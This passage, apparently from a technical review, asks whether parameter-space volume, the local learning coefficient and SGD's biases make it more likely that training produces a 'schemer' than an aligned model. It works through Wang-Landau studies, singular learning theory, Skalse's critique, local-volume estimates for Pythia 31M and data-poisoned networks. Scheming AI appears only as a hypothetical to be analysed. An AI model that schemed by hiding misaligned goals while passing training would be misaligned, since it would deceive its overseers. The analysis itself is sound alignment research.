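Pakman and colleagues presented their study as a way to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which had found strong support for the volume hypothesis. Yang and colleagues borrowed a method from molecular simulation, treating the parameters as particle positions and the training loss as energy. They used a variant of the Wang-Landau algorithm to estimate the volume of parameter space at each combination of training loss and test performance. Entropy is the logarithm of that volume, so "high-entropy" solutions are those in the part of parameter space with the most volume.

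An earlier study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), used Wang-Landau on a small network that learned to classify points on a spiral. Among networks with no training errors, those with the most volume had very high test accuracy, and their accuracy increased with depth. Yang and colleagues extended the approach to four tasks and found that high-entropy solutions generally did better than those SGD reached. According to the journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), the advantage was larger in narrower networks. Pakman and colleagues note that it disappeared in one of the tasks when the network was wide enough.

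Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to training set size, since Peleg and Hein used a few dozen images and Yang and colleagues, they say, used large datasets. But for handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues used only 250 training images, and their high-entropy networks had a test accuracy of 76%, compared with 68% for SGD. With 300 digits, Pakman and colleagues found the reverse, with 67–71% for random settings and 77–84% for SGD. These training sets are almost the same size, so something else must explain why SGD did worse in one study and better in the other.

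One possible explanation is the networks themselves, since Pakman and colleagues restricted the weights to two values and Yang and colleagues found that width matters. Another is how well each group trained its networks. An accuracy of 68% is low compared with what SGD achieved in the binary networks on a similar number of digits, though the networks differ too much for a direct comparison. The experiment with large starting weights showed that weak training can make random draws look as good as SGD. Data size may also contribute, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it is the main explanation.

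The studies also disagree on how a network's dimensions affect random solutions.

| Study | Effect of more width on random solutions | Effect of more depth on random solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Little or none | Less accurate |
| Alexander and colleagues | Less accurate | More accurate |
| Pakman and colleagues | Slightly more accurate in five of six cases | Mixed |

Pakman and colleagues attribute the differences between their results and Peleg and Hein's to the particular networks and datasets used. That seems plausible, but it means nobody can yet predict from a network's width and depth how well its typical solution will generalize.

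### What carries over to large models

Guess and Check will never be practical for a large model. Suppose each new training example ruled out only 1% of the networks that fit all the earlier ones. After a million examples, *P*(*S*) would be 0.99<sup>1,000,000</sup>, and finding a network that fits them all would take about 10<sup>4,365</sup> draws on average. The Wang-Landau algorithm doesn't need that many draws, but it took weeks even for small binary networks. Claims about the volume of solutions in large models therefore have to rely on extrapolation or on measurements around individual trained networks.

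Random draws did far better than guessing in every image task, which supports the claim that a network's design already favours solutions that generalize. But the results for binary networks show that SGD can favour one kind of solution by far more than the factor of about ten reported in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* An argument that schemers have more volume than aligned models would therefore also need a reason to think that SGD doesn't strongly favour whichever class has less volume.

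It is harder to say which class such a preference would help. In these studies, a network generalizes if it correctly labels new images of the same kind as the training images. A schemer could pass that test as easily as an aligned model. SGD's preference for larger margins improved accuracy on digits, but there is no evidence on whether it would favour one kind of goal over another.

The trend with data size doesn't fill this gap, even if it continues well beyond 600 images. More images brought random solutions closer to trained ones because each image excluded some of the networks that would have mislabelled the test set. An example on which schemers and aligned models behave identically excludes neither, so a developer could add millions of such examples without bringing the odds that SGD produces a schemer rather than an aligned model any closer to the ratio of their volumes.

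## The local learning coefficient as a measure of volume around a solution

In a large model, researchers can start from one trained network and estimate how quickly the low-loss volume around it shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens. The main tool for this is the local learning coefficient (LLC, or λ). It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted his work to the neighbourhood of a single solution.

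### Why counting flat directions is not enough

The low-loss region around a trained network is usually shaped more like a set of valleys than a bowl. Some valleys come from symmetries such as rescaling, which every ReLU network has at almost every parameter setting. Others exist only at particular solutions. For example, a network with four hidden units might learn a function that needs only three. If the fourth unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. If the fourth unit instead duplicates the third, their outgoing weights can vary as long as their sum stays the same. A network that needed all four units could not vary its weights in either of these ways.

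The usual tool for finding flat directions is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which gives the curvature in every direction. But the loss can rise even along a direction with zero curvature. For example, *w*<sup>4</sup> has zero curvature at *w* = 0 but increases on both sides.

The Hessian also fails to describe the loss where valleys cross. A tiny network with one incoming weight, one outgoing weight and no nonlinearity has the output *w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>*x*. If the correct output is always 0 and *x*<sup>2</sup> averages 1, the mean squared error is *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>*w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>. This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so two valleys cross at the origin. The Hessian there is zero in every direction, as if neither weight affected the loss, but the loss rises when both weights move away from zero.

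The table compares five losses on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. The last column gives the area where the loss is at most 10<sup>−6</sup>.

| Loss | Flat directions in the Hessian at the origin | λ | *m* | Low-loss area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0000031 |
| *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.004 |
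| *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>4</sup> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>4</sup> | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0037 |
| *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>*w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.032 |
| *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>*w*<sub>2</sub><sup>4</sup> | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The last three losses have the same number of flat directions, but their low-loss areas differ by a factor of almost 70. The second and third losses have different numbers of flat directions but nearly equal low-loss areas.

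### The volume law

Let *V*(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. Watanabe showed that for small ε, under certain smoothness conditions,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε<sup>λ</sup> (log 1/ε)<sup>*m*−1</sup>

Here log is the natural logarithm, λ is the local learning coefficient, *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity, and *c* is a constant. When *m* is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2<sup>λ</sup>, so specifying a setting twice as precisely in terms of loss takes λ extra bits.

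For *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>, the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε. That gives λ = 1 and an area of about 3.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> at a tolerance of 10<sup>−6</sup>. For *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>*w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>, the product of the weights must lie between −√ε and √ε. The region is a cross with long, thin arms, and its area within the square is

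4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

At the same tolerance, this area is 0.004 × 7.9, or about 0.032, roughly 10,000 times the area of the disc. As ε shrinks, the logarithmic term dominates, so λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2.

When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each parameter, λ is the sum of the parameters' contributions. A quadratic term contributes 1/2, a quartic term contributes 1/4, and a parameter with no effect contributes nothing. An ordinary statistical model with *d* parameters, in which different settings always make different predictions, has λ = *d*/2. In a neural network, λ can be far smaller than this. λ also depends on the data, because a parameter that affects only inputs absent from the data contributes nothing.

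In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn against thinking of λ as the breadth of a basin. Multiplying the first loss in the table by 100 makes the bowl steeper and reduces the low-loss area to a hundredth of its size, but λ is still 1, because steepness affects only *c*. A solution with a lower λ is therefore sure to have more volume only when the tolerance is small enough. For example, if its *c* were a billion times smaller than another solution's and its λ lower by 1, it would have less volume at every tolerance above 10<sup>−9</sup>.

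Ignoring *c* also has the advantage that the measure depends on fewer choices. Lau and colleagues proved that no smooth, reversible change of parameters alters λ, whereas rescaling a ReLU unit, as in the earlier example, can change a setting's density under a Gaussian by a factor of more than 10<sup>105</sup>. λ also doesn't depend on the initialization distribution, provided the distribution has positive density around the solution. It does depend on the size of the neighbourhood, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out. The coefficient of a region is the smallest coefficient of any solution in it, so a larger neighbourhood may include a point with a lower λ.

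### How the posterior trades loss against volume

With *n* independent training examples, the posterior weights each parameter setting by its prior density times e<sup>−*nL*</sup>, where *L* is the average loss per example. A setting whose loss is much more than 1/*n* above the local minimum gets very little weight. The posterior probability of a whole neighbourhood is therefore roughly e<sup>−*nL*</sup> × *V*(1/*n*), with *L* now standing for the loss at the solution. Taking the negative logarithm and inserting the volume law gives Watanabe's free-energy formula:

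*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + a constant

*F* is the free energy, and the neighbourhood with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. The first two terms usually matter most. If solutions *A* and *B* have equal loss, the first term cancels and the odds of *A* against *B* are about

*n*<sup>−Δλ</sup>, where Δλ = λ<sub>*A*</sub> − λ<sub>*B*</sub>

up to a constant and powers of log *n*. Suppose a schemer and an aligned model have the same training loss and the schemer's coefficient is higher by 5. With a million examples, the odds would be about 10<sup>30</sup> to one against the schemer. If its coefficient were lower by 5, they would be 10<sup>30</sup> to one in its favour.

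Each new example tightens the tolerance here, even if both solutions predict it equally well, and the volume around the solution with the higher λ shrinks faster. In the earlier result, a function either fitted an example or didn't, so examples on which two functions agreed left the ratio of their volumes unchanged.

The number of solutions still matters. If there were 10<sup>30</sup> separate schemer basins for every aligned one, each with a coefficient higher by 5 and all with similar constants, the greater number of schemer basins would offset their higher coefficients at a million examples. At ten million, the aligned model would be favored by 100,000 to one.

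A solution with a lower λ can also win despite a higher loss, as long as *n* isn't too large. Suppose *A* has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while *B* has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 20. Ignoring the smaller terms, *A*'s free energy minus *B*'s is

0.01*n* − 10 log *n*

With 1,000 examples this is about −59, which favours *A* by more than 10<sup>25</sup> to one. The two are equally favoured at about 9,100 examples, and with 20,000 *B* is favoured by more than 10<sup>43</sup> to one. The posterior can therefore move quite suddenly from a simple, less accurate solution to a complicated, more accurate one. If two models had the same loss on every training example, the loss term would never cause such a crossover, however much data there was.

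### How to estimate the coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ directly for a typical trained network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by randomly varying the parameters around their trained setting, *w*\*, and recording how much the loss rises.

1. Record the loss at *w*\* and start there.
2. Take a small batch of examples and change the parameters by (*s*/2) × [−(*n*/log *n*)∇*L*(*w*) + γ(*w*\* − *w*)] + √*s* ξ, where *s* is the step size and ξ is Gaussian noise. This is the Langevin dynamics described earlier, plus a term with γ that pulls the network back towards *w*\*.
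3. Repeat this for hundreds or thousands of steps and discard the early ones, before the loss has levelled off.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at *w*\*, and multiply by *n*/log *n*.

Dividing *n* by log *n* makes the walk "hotter", so it explores settings with a somewhat higher loss than the ordinary posterior would.

The case of a single parameter shows why the result approximates λ. If the loss is *aw*<sup>2</sup> and the pull is negligible, the walk samples from a Gaussian distribution with an average loss of (log *n*)/(2*n*). Multiplying by *n*/log *n* gives 1/2 for any steepness *a*. The same calculation gives 1/4 for *aw*<sup>4</sup> and 0 for an unused parameter, which matches their contributions to λ. For a network trained on a million examples, an average rise of 0.01 in the loss would give an estimate of about 724.

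The settings vary a great deal between networks.

| Network | Step size | Steps | Pull γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network, about 1,000 parameters | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 10,000 | 1 |
| Deep linear network, about 100 million parameters | 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 50,000 | 1 |
| ResNet18, an image network | 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 2,500–3,000 | 1 |
| Two-layer language transformer | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 20 walks of 200 | 100 |

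Lau and colleagues found that the step size is the most important setting. If it is too small, the walk doesn't spread out in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors make the estimate too high or even infinite. The estimate can also be negative if the walk finds a place with a lower loss than *w*\*. A stronger pull toward *w*\* prevents that, but a very strong one outweighs the loss, and the estimate then depends little on the shape of the valley. Hoogland and colleagues add that settings that work at the end of training may fail on earlier versions of the same network.

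The theory also has gaps. Lau and colleagues have conjectured but not proved that the pull towards *w*\* gives the same coefficient as a strict boundary around the neighbourhood. The definition also requires *w*\* to be a local minimum of the loss over the whole data distribution, and a network's parameters normally aren't at one in the middle of training. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training, and they consider the reason an open problem.

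Deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear units, provide the best check on accuracy. Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for their learning coefficients, and the estimates of Lau and colleagues closely matched it in networks with up to 100 million parameters. The true values are unknown for ReLU networks and transformers of realistic size, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates for similar networks rather than relying on the absolute numbers.

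The estimates of λ were around 1,000 for a ReLU network with 1.9 million parameters that classified handwritten digits, and they varied little across 80 training runs. An ordinary statistical model of that size would have a λ of about 930,000.

Even small errors matter when comparing solutions, however. With the 60,000 training images in that experiment, a 1% error in a λ of 1,000 would change the odds between two solutions by a factor of about 10<sup>48</sup>. In one of the transformers that Hoogland and colleagues studied, repeated estimates had a standard deviation of only 4.2. But they used about a million samples, so an error of that size, taken at face value, would change the odds by a factor of about 10<sup>25</sup>. The estimator is precise enough to rank two solutions with very different coefficients, but not a schemer and an aligned model whose coefficients are close.

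### What the coefficient tracks in trained networks

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on small colour photographs while varying the learning rate, the batch size or the momentum, which carries some of each step over into the next. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. Most of the networks reached almost zero training loss, so the loss couldn't explain these differences. The training method therefore affects which of many equally good fits SGD finds. The posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate or momentum, so the free-energy formula can't predict how much these settings change which solution SGD finds.

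Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ through the training of two small transformers and used the points where it levelled off to divide training into stages. They then checked whether these stages matched changes in the networks' behavior. The first network was a language model with about three million parameters.

| Training steps | Change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
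| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of several tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some parts begin to look back at the previous token; λ falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other parts look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it |

In the third and fourth stages, the model forms a circuit that lets it complete an unusual surname the second time the name appears in a text. The group found no significant change in a fifth stage. The first four stages appeared in all five training runs they compared.

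The second network, with about 50,000 parameters, was trained to infer a linear rule from pairs of numbers and apply it to a new input. It did not use the earlier pairs for the first 1,000 steps but had learned to by step 40,000. From then until step 320,000, λ fell. Over that period the network kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on those with unusually large inputs. Many weights in its final normalization layer also went to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other parameters and may explain part of the fall in λ. A lower λ came with worse behaviour on unfamiliar inputs here, although it had come with better test accuracy in ResNet18.

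Hessian-based measures missed three of the four stage boundaries in this network, and for part of training the curvature fell while λ was still rising. A stage in which λ rises and the loss falls fits the trade-off in the free-energy formula. A lower λ at the same loss would reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say there is no full account of why λ fell in some stages. They describe the two networks as case studies and don't claim that changes in λ cause the changes in behaviour.

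In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) linked λ to compression in larger models. They studied the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in training. They compressed each model until its loss rose by a fixed amount, for example by storing every weight with fewer bits. Models with higher estimates of λ tended to be less compressible, and when the group reduced the bits per weight, the relationship was linear over a large part of training. They treat this as an independent check on the estimates, since nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. The results support the ordering of the models by λ more than the exact values. Because this group overlaps with the others, outsiders still need to test the method.

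Urdshals and colleagues also proved a theorem about why λ and compression should be related. Suppose a sender wants to transmit *n* examples to a receiver who knows the network's design but not its parameters. The sender can first describe a parameter setting, only as precisely as the data justify, and then encode the examples using that setting's predictions. If some setting of the network describes the source of the data exactly, there is a code whose extra cost, compared with knowing the source from the start, is

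λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + a constant

Solutions with more volume get shorter descriptions because the sender can specify them less precisely. For the digit network, with a λ of about 1,000 and 60,000 images, the first term alone comes to about 16,000 bits.

This bases Hubinger's bit-counting on the network's parameters instead of an idealized computer, which answers part of Belrose's complaint. The bits needed for an aligned objective or a long-term goal could in principle be measured the same way. Hoogland and colleagues mention later work that estimates λ for individual parts of a network and on different data, which would be a step in that direction. But experiments so far have measured whole solutions and components such as attention heads, not goals.

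### Skalse's criticism and the replies

A theory in which learning favours solutions with a low λ explains generalization only if those solutions also generalize. Joar Skalse, a coauthor of the 2019 work on threshold units, made this objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). What a network tends to learn depends on its prior over parameters and its parameter-function map. In his view, the theory abstracts away from both, so it can't explain why networks favour simple functions. He argued that a polynomial learner with 15 parameters, to which the theory applies, would favour a complicated curve over a flat line when fitting a single data point.

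Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who coauthored the work of Lau and colleagues, wasn't sure about that particular polynomial but agreed that such learners can exist. Lau and colleagues give a clear example in their response to Skalse. A model has one parameter *w* between 0 and 1 and computes

*w*<sup>8</sup>*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + (1 − *w*<sup>8</sup>)*f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)

where *f*<sub>1</sub> is a simple function, such as copying the input, and *f*<sub>2</sub> is a random lookup table. It computes *f*<sub>1</sub> at *w* = 1, where λ is 1/2, and *f*<sub>2</sub> at *w* = 0, where λ is 1/16. If the loss is the square of the unwanted function's share, a tolerance of 10<sup>−6</sup> allows 42% of the values of *w* for the lookup table and about 0.01% for the simple function. The theory correctly predicts that this model favours the lookup table.

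Lau and colleagues conclude that λ measures how complex a solution is for a particular model, not how complex the task is. They agree that it would be circular to explain a network's simplicity bias by its preference for low λ. They find the example contrived, because a real network's parameters act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They suspect that λ and description length may be related in real networks.

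Murfet separated two questions. One is how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, and he thought the theory came close to answering it. The other is why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data, and he said the existing results were "far from resolving" it. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also conceded that some introductions to the theory had misled readers on the point. But he thought the theory had made progress by giving the average error on new data as approximately

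*L*<sub>0</sub> + (λ + ν)/*n*

where *L*<sub>0</sub> is roughly the loss of the best solution and ν measures how much the predictions fluctuate across the posterior. The question then becomes why these three quantities are small for neural networks on natural data.

*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objects that the theory does take the map from parameters to predictions into account, since that map is the reason the polynomial example behaves as it does. This is correct, but most of Skalse's point still holds, because the theory describes what follows from the geometry of a given map without explaining why the map of a ReLU network or a transformer should give simple functions a low λ.

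Skalse preferred to explain generalization by random networks' bias towards simple functions and the similarity between SGD and random sampling. One commenter replied that the upper limit on a function's volume holds for any map with a short description, including polynomial fits that generalize badly, so it can't explain why neural networks generalize better. Neither the experiments with random networks nor singular learning theory fully explains this difference.

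Skalse's other main objection was that the theory's results hold in the limit of infinite data. The approach to that limit can be slow, as the loss *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>*w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> shows. In the limit, the low-loss area concentrates around the origin, where the valleys cross, but at a tolerance of 10<sup>−6</sup> only 42% of it lies within 0.1 of zero in both weights, and at 10<sup>−12</sup> only 69% does. The theorems also assume a smoother loss than ReLU networks have. Murfet considered it an empirical question whether the limit is informative at realistic sizes. He said the free-energy formula had worked surprisingly well with little data in very small networks, but that its usefulness for large language models was an open question. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* also asks for which problems and at what scales the theory's predictions hold.

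Skalse's criticism is less damaging for a trained network that researchers can measure, because the estimator uses that network's actual parameter-function map. It matters more for predictions about models nobody has trained. Singular learning theory gives no general reason to expect a lower λ for schemers than for aligned models, or the reverse.

Murfet also corrected a common reading of the free-energy formula, that the posterior favours solutions that dominate large regions of parameter space. The total volume of a region affects only the constant term, while λ measures how quickly the volume of nearly correct settings shrinks as the allowed error is reduced. With a million examples, lowering λ by 1 multiplies a region's posterior weight by a million, but one region could have 10<sup>100</sup> times the prior volume of another. Comparing their shares of parameter space at a realistic amount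 of data therefore requires estimating the volumes themselves.

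## Estimating the chance of drawing a particular trained network

The LLC gives only the rate at which the volume around a solution shrinks, but Scherlis and Belrose tried to estimate the volume itself. They start from one trained network, which they call the anchor, and estimate the probability that randomly drawn starting parameters land in the region around it where networks behave almost the same way. This probability is the anchor's local volume.

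To mark out the region, one chooses a cost, which measures how far a network's behaviour departs from what is wanted, and a limit ε. A parameter setting belongs to the region if the cost stays below ε along the whole straight line from the anchor to that setting. The local volume is then

∫ *p*(θ) dθ, taken over the region

where *p* is the initialization distribution.

Scherlis and Belrose define two versions. In the first, the cost is the average loss on a labelled dataset, so the region contains networks that do well on the data, whatever mistakes they make. In the second, the cost is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the anchor, which measures how much a network's output probabilities differ from the anchor's. For one input it is

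*D* = sum over outputs *y* of *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))

where *p*(*y*) is the probability the anchor gives to output *y* and *q*(*y*) is the probability the other network gives to it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the anchor gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, a network that gives them 57% and 43% is about 0.01 nats away.

The loss version is closer to the volume hypothesis, which is about all networks with a low loss. The KL version is stricter, because a network must also reproduce the anchor's mistakes. The KL version needs no labels, and the KL divergence at the anchor is always zero, so it also works for a half-trained network. Scherlis and Belrose used it in all their experiments. Both versions measure behaviour only on the chosen inputs, so if a schemer and an aligned model behaved identically on those inputs, the region around one could include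 the other.

### Measuring a region from the inside

The method extends one that Huang, Emam and colleagues used in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. For a network with *n* parameters, it works as follows.

1. Choose a direction in parameter space at random.
2. Move away from the anchor in that direction and search for the distance *r* at which the cost reaches ε.
3. Integrate the initialization density along the line from the anchor to *r*, weighting each distance *s* by *s*<sup>*n*−1</sup>.
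4. Repeat for many directions, average the results, and multiply by the surface area of an *n*-dimensional sphere of radius 1.

The weighting is needed because there is more space further out. In three dimensions, for example, a sphere of radius 2 has four times the surface of a sphere of radius 1. If one uses ordinary geometric volume instead of the initialization density, the formula becomes

*V* = ω<sub>*n*</sub> × average of *r*<sup>*n*</sup>

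where ω<sub>*n*</sub> is the volume of an *n*-dimensional ball of radius 1.

The volume is hard to estimate from a sample of directions because the distance the region extends in each direction is raised to the power of the number of parameters. With a million parameters, a direction in which the region extends 1% further counts 1.01<sup>1,000,000</sup> times as much, or about 10<sup>4,321</sup>. The widest direction in the sample therefore determines almost the whole average, and wider directions that the sample missed may account for most of the true volume.

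An ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 unit from the centre along half its axes and 10 units along the other half has the same volume as a ball of radius √10, about 3.16. But a random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the surface, so nearly every measured distance is close to 1.41. A volume estimate based on these distances is typically too low by a factor of about 10<sup>352</sup>, and measuring a few thousand more directions would hardly improve it.

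Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error with importance sampling, which samples the wide directions more often and corrects for the uneven sampling. They multiply each random direction *u* by a matrix **P** that stretches it along the flatter axes to get a vector *v*. They then measure the radius *r* along *v* and divide *r*<sup>*n*</sup> by |*v*|<sup>*n*</sup>, where |*v*| is the length of *v*. **P** has determinant 1, so it doesn't change volumes. If **P** matched the ellipsoid's proportions exactly, every direction would give the correct volume.

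Nobody knows the right proportions for a real network, but the Adam optimizer already keeps a running average of the squared slope for each parameter. A small average suggests a flat direction, so Scherlis and Belrose used these averages to build **P**. In a network with 4,810 parameters, this worked about as well as calculating each parameter's curvature. Using the full Hessian, which also describes how parameters interact, was hardly better than no correction, and they don't know why.

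If two such corrections give different volumes for the same network, the larger volume is almost certainly more accurate. The estimate would be right on average over infinitely many runs, and a volume can't be negative, so the chance that one run overestimates the volume by a factor of 10<sup>*m*</sup> or more is at most 1 in 10<sup>*m*</sup>. Large overestimates are therefore extremely rare, whereas underestimates by millions of orders of magnitude are normal without a correction.

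### The figure for Pythia 31M

Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They measured KL divergence on 20 passages of text, 10,926 tokens in all, with a limit of 0.01 nats. The probability of drawing such a network from its initialization distribution came out at about

10<sup>−360,000,000</sup>

Multiplying the exponent by log<sub>2</sub> 10, about 3.32, converts this to roughly 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per parameter. An ordinary computer format uses only 32. The excess could mean that the estimated volume is too low, or that training moved many weights to values that are very improbable at initialization, which makes the initialization distribution an inefficient code for them. Either way, 1.2 billion bits is best treated as an upper limit on the information needed to pick out the region.

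Making the limit of 0.01 nats ten times stricter would lower the probability by a factor of about 10<sup>15,500,000</sup>, but this changes the exponent by only 4%. The volume shrank roughly in proportion to ε<sup>*n*/2</sup>, as it would if the KL divergence rose quadratically in every direction. Measured LLCs are far below *n*/2. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of the training loss, or from the Gaussian distribution, which gives little weight to distant points along flat directions.

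Local volume fell during training. In Pythia it dropped quickly at first, then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. This is expected if a network takes more bits to describe as it learns more. A smaller volume is not in itself a sign of a bad solution, since an untrained network has more volume than a useful one.

### Networks trained to generalize badly

The poisoned networks that Belrose and Pope cited against the overfitting parody offer a more direct test, because they fit the training data as well as ordinary networks do. Goldstein's group produced them by minimizing

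(1 − β) × average of −log *p* on the training set + β × average of −log(1 − *p*) on the poison set

where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The second term is the reward for wrong answers. β is the fraction of each batch that comes from the poison set, so raising it produces networks that generalize worse.

The group tried this on photographs of house numbers, with 531,000 extra images available for poisoning. An ordinary network and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly, but the ordinary network's test accuracy was 97.1% and the poisoned network's was 28.2%. The group then measured the basin around each network, meaning the region where the training loss stayed below 0.1, using 3,000 random directions and without correcting for rare wide ones. The basins around networks that generalized well had at least 10<sup>10,000</sup> times the volume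 of those around networks that generalized badly.

A small difference in width is enough to produce such a ratio. In a network with 270,000 parameters, about the size of one the group used for another image task, a basin that is 9% wider in every direction has more than 10<sup>10,000</sup> times the volume. The group attributes the difference in width to the poisoned network's boundaries between classes, which lie very close to the training examples. In a two-dimensional test problem, some training points sat on small islands surrounded by the other class. A slight change to the weights moves the boundary and leaves those points on the wrong side.

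Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison with ConvNeXt Atto, an image network with 3.4 million parameters, trained on small colour photographs. The poisoned network again had a smaller local volume than the ordinary one, with or without importance sampling. This was true on both new images and ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. But for much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume, apparently because the second term was slowing its learning. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on the poison set and on other new images began to diverge sharply.

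These comparisons support the claim that a typical poisoned solution is much less likely to be drawn at random than a typical ordinary one. They don't show that poisoned solutions have less volume in total, because nobody counted the basins. There are 9<sup>531,000</sup> ways to give every extra house number a wrong label, or about 10<sup>507,000</sup>. Many of those labellings could share a basin and most may be very hard to represent, but a ratio of 10<sup>10,000</sup> between individual basins doesn't establish which kind of solution has more total volume. The experiments with randomly drawn networks are better evidence, since the chance of drawing each kind of solution depends on its total volume.

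### When the smaller basin generalizes better

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found that poisoning had the same effect on networks trained on handwritten digits and colour photographs. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was usually enough to make the basin noticeably smaller. They then compared the poisoned networks with networks trained on additional correctly labelled examples, which earlier studies had not done.

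They measured the basins of several networks using the loss on the same 60 digits. Some networks had trained on only those 60, while others had trained on up to 60,000 and so also fitted the 60. The networks trained on all the digits had much smaller basins than those trained on 60, although their test accuracy was higher (97.7% compared with 67.5%). With more training data, the largest basins vanished because networks that had seen only 60 digits made too many errors on the new ones. The more accurate networks then had the largest basins of those compared, even though their basins had usually shrunk too.

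In these image tasks, volume predicted which solutions training would find but not which were best. Grokking is another case where volume didn't predict quality. Fan and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 500. The training loss hardly changed, but the test accuracy rose sharply while the basin steadily shrank. The final network had learned a simple rule, but the rule apparently needed precisely set weights.

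The prediction about training also had exceptions. In modular arithmetic and the two-dimensional problem, with enough data, training sometimes ended in basins smaller than those of networks trained on more examples. Fan and colleagues note that the differences were no bigger than the variation between runs. They suggest that there may be many such small basins, with a large combined volume. If so, these cases would be consistent with the volume hypothesis, but measuring one schemer and one aligned model could never show which class has more volume.

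### What a local estimate leaves out

Local volume covers a single region, so it misses every network that computes the same function elsewhere in parameter space. Copies that differ only in the order of their units are easy to allow for. A layer with 1,000 interchangeable units has about 10<sup>2,568</sup> orderings, but that exponent is negligible next to the 360 million for Pythia, and the correction would apply equally to a schemer and an aligned model of the same design. Networks that arrive at the same behaviour by a different internal route are much harder to allow for, because nobody has a list of them. Local volume also includes only settings that can be reached in a straight line from the anchor, so it excludes those reachable only by a curved path of equally good networks.

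The low bias could also distort comparisons. The estimate misses more of a region with a few very long directions than of a rounder region with the same volume. If the regions for schemers and aligned models had different shapes, their estimated volumes could differ even if their true volumes were equal. Scherlis and Belrose show the uncorrected estimates alongside the corrected ones partly because a correction might suit one anchor better than another. They say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

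Most measures of flatness have a further problem, which Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017. Rescaling a network's weights can make a solution look arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network computes. For example, if a network outputs *w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>*x*, the correct output is *x*, and *x*<sup>2</sup> averages 1, then the loss is (*w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> − 1)<sup>2</sup>. The largest curvature is 4 at *w*<sub>1</sub> = *w*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and about 200 at *w*<sub>1</sub> = 10 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, although the function is the same.

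Geometric volume avoids the problem in this example because stretching one weight tenfold and shrinking the other tenfold preserves area, but other rescalings can change the volume. A ReLU unit in a digit classifier might have 784 incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and bias and halving the outgoing weights multiplies the volume of the region by 2<sup>775</sup>. Goldstein's group and Fan and colleagues dealt with this by scaling their random directions to the size of the network's weights.

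The initialization distribution specifies the measure, but rescaled copies of a network still have different local volumes, so the result depends on which copy SGD reaches. A function's total volume doesn't have this problem because it includes all the copies.

EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, later found that local volume did not track properties it was supposed to reflect. The group varied the number of layers, the weight size and the type of unit, with 100 random starts for each combination. Local volume did not tend to shrink with more layers and larger weights, as one might have expected because Teney and colleagues had shown that random tanh networks compute more complex functions when both increase. In networks trained on modular addition, ReLU and GELU units gave similar local volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked. The group concluded that a single number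 is unlikely to capture a network's biases.

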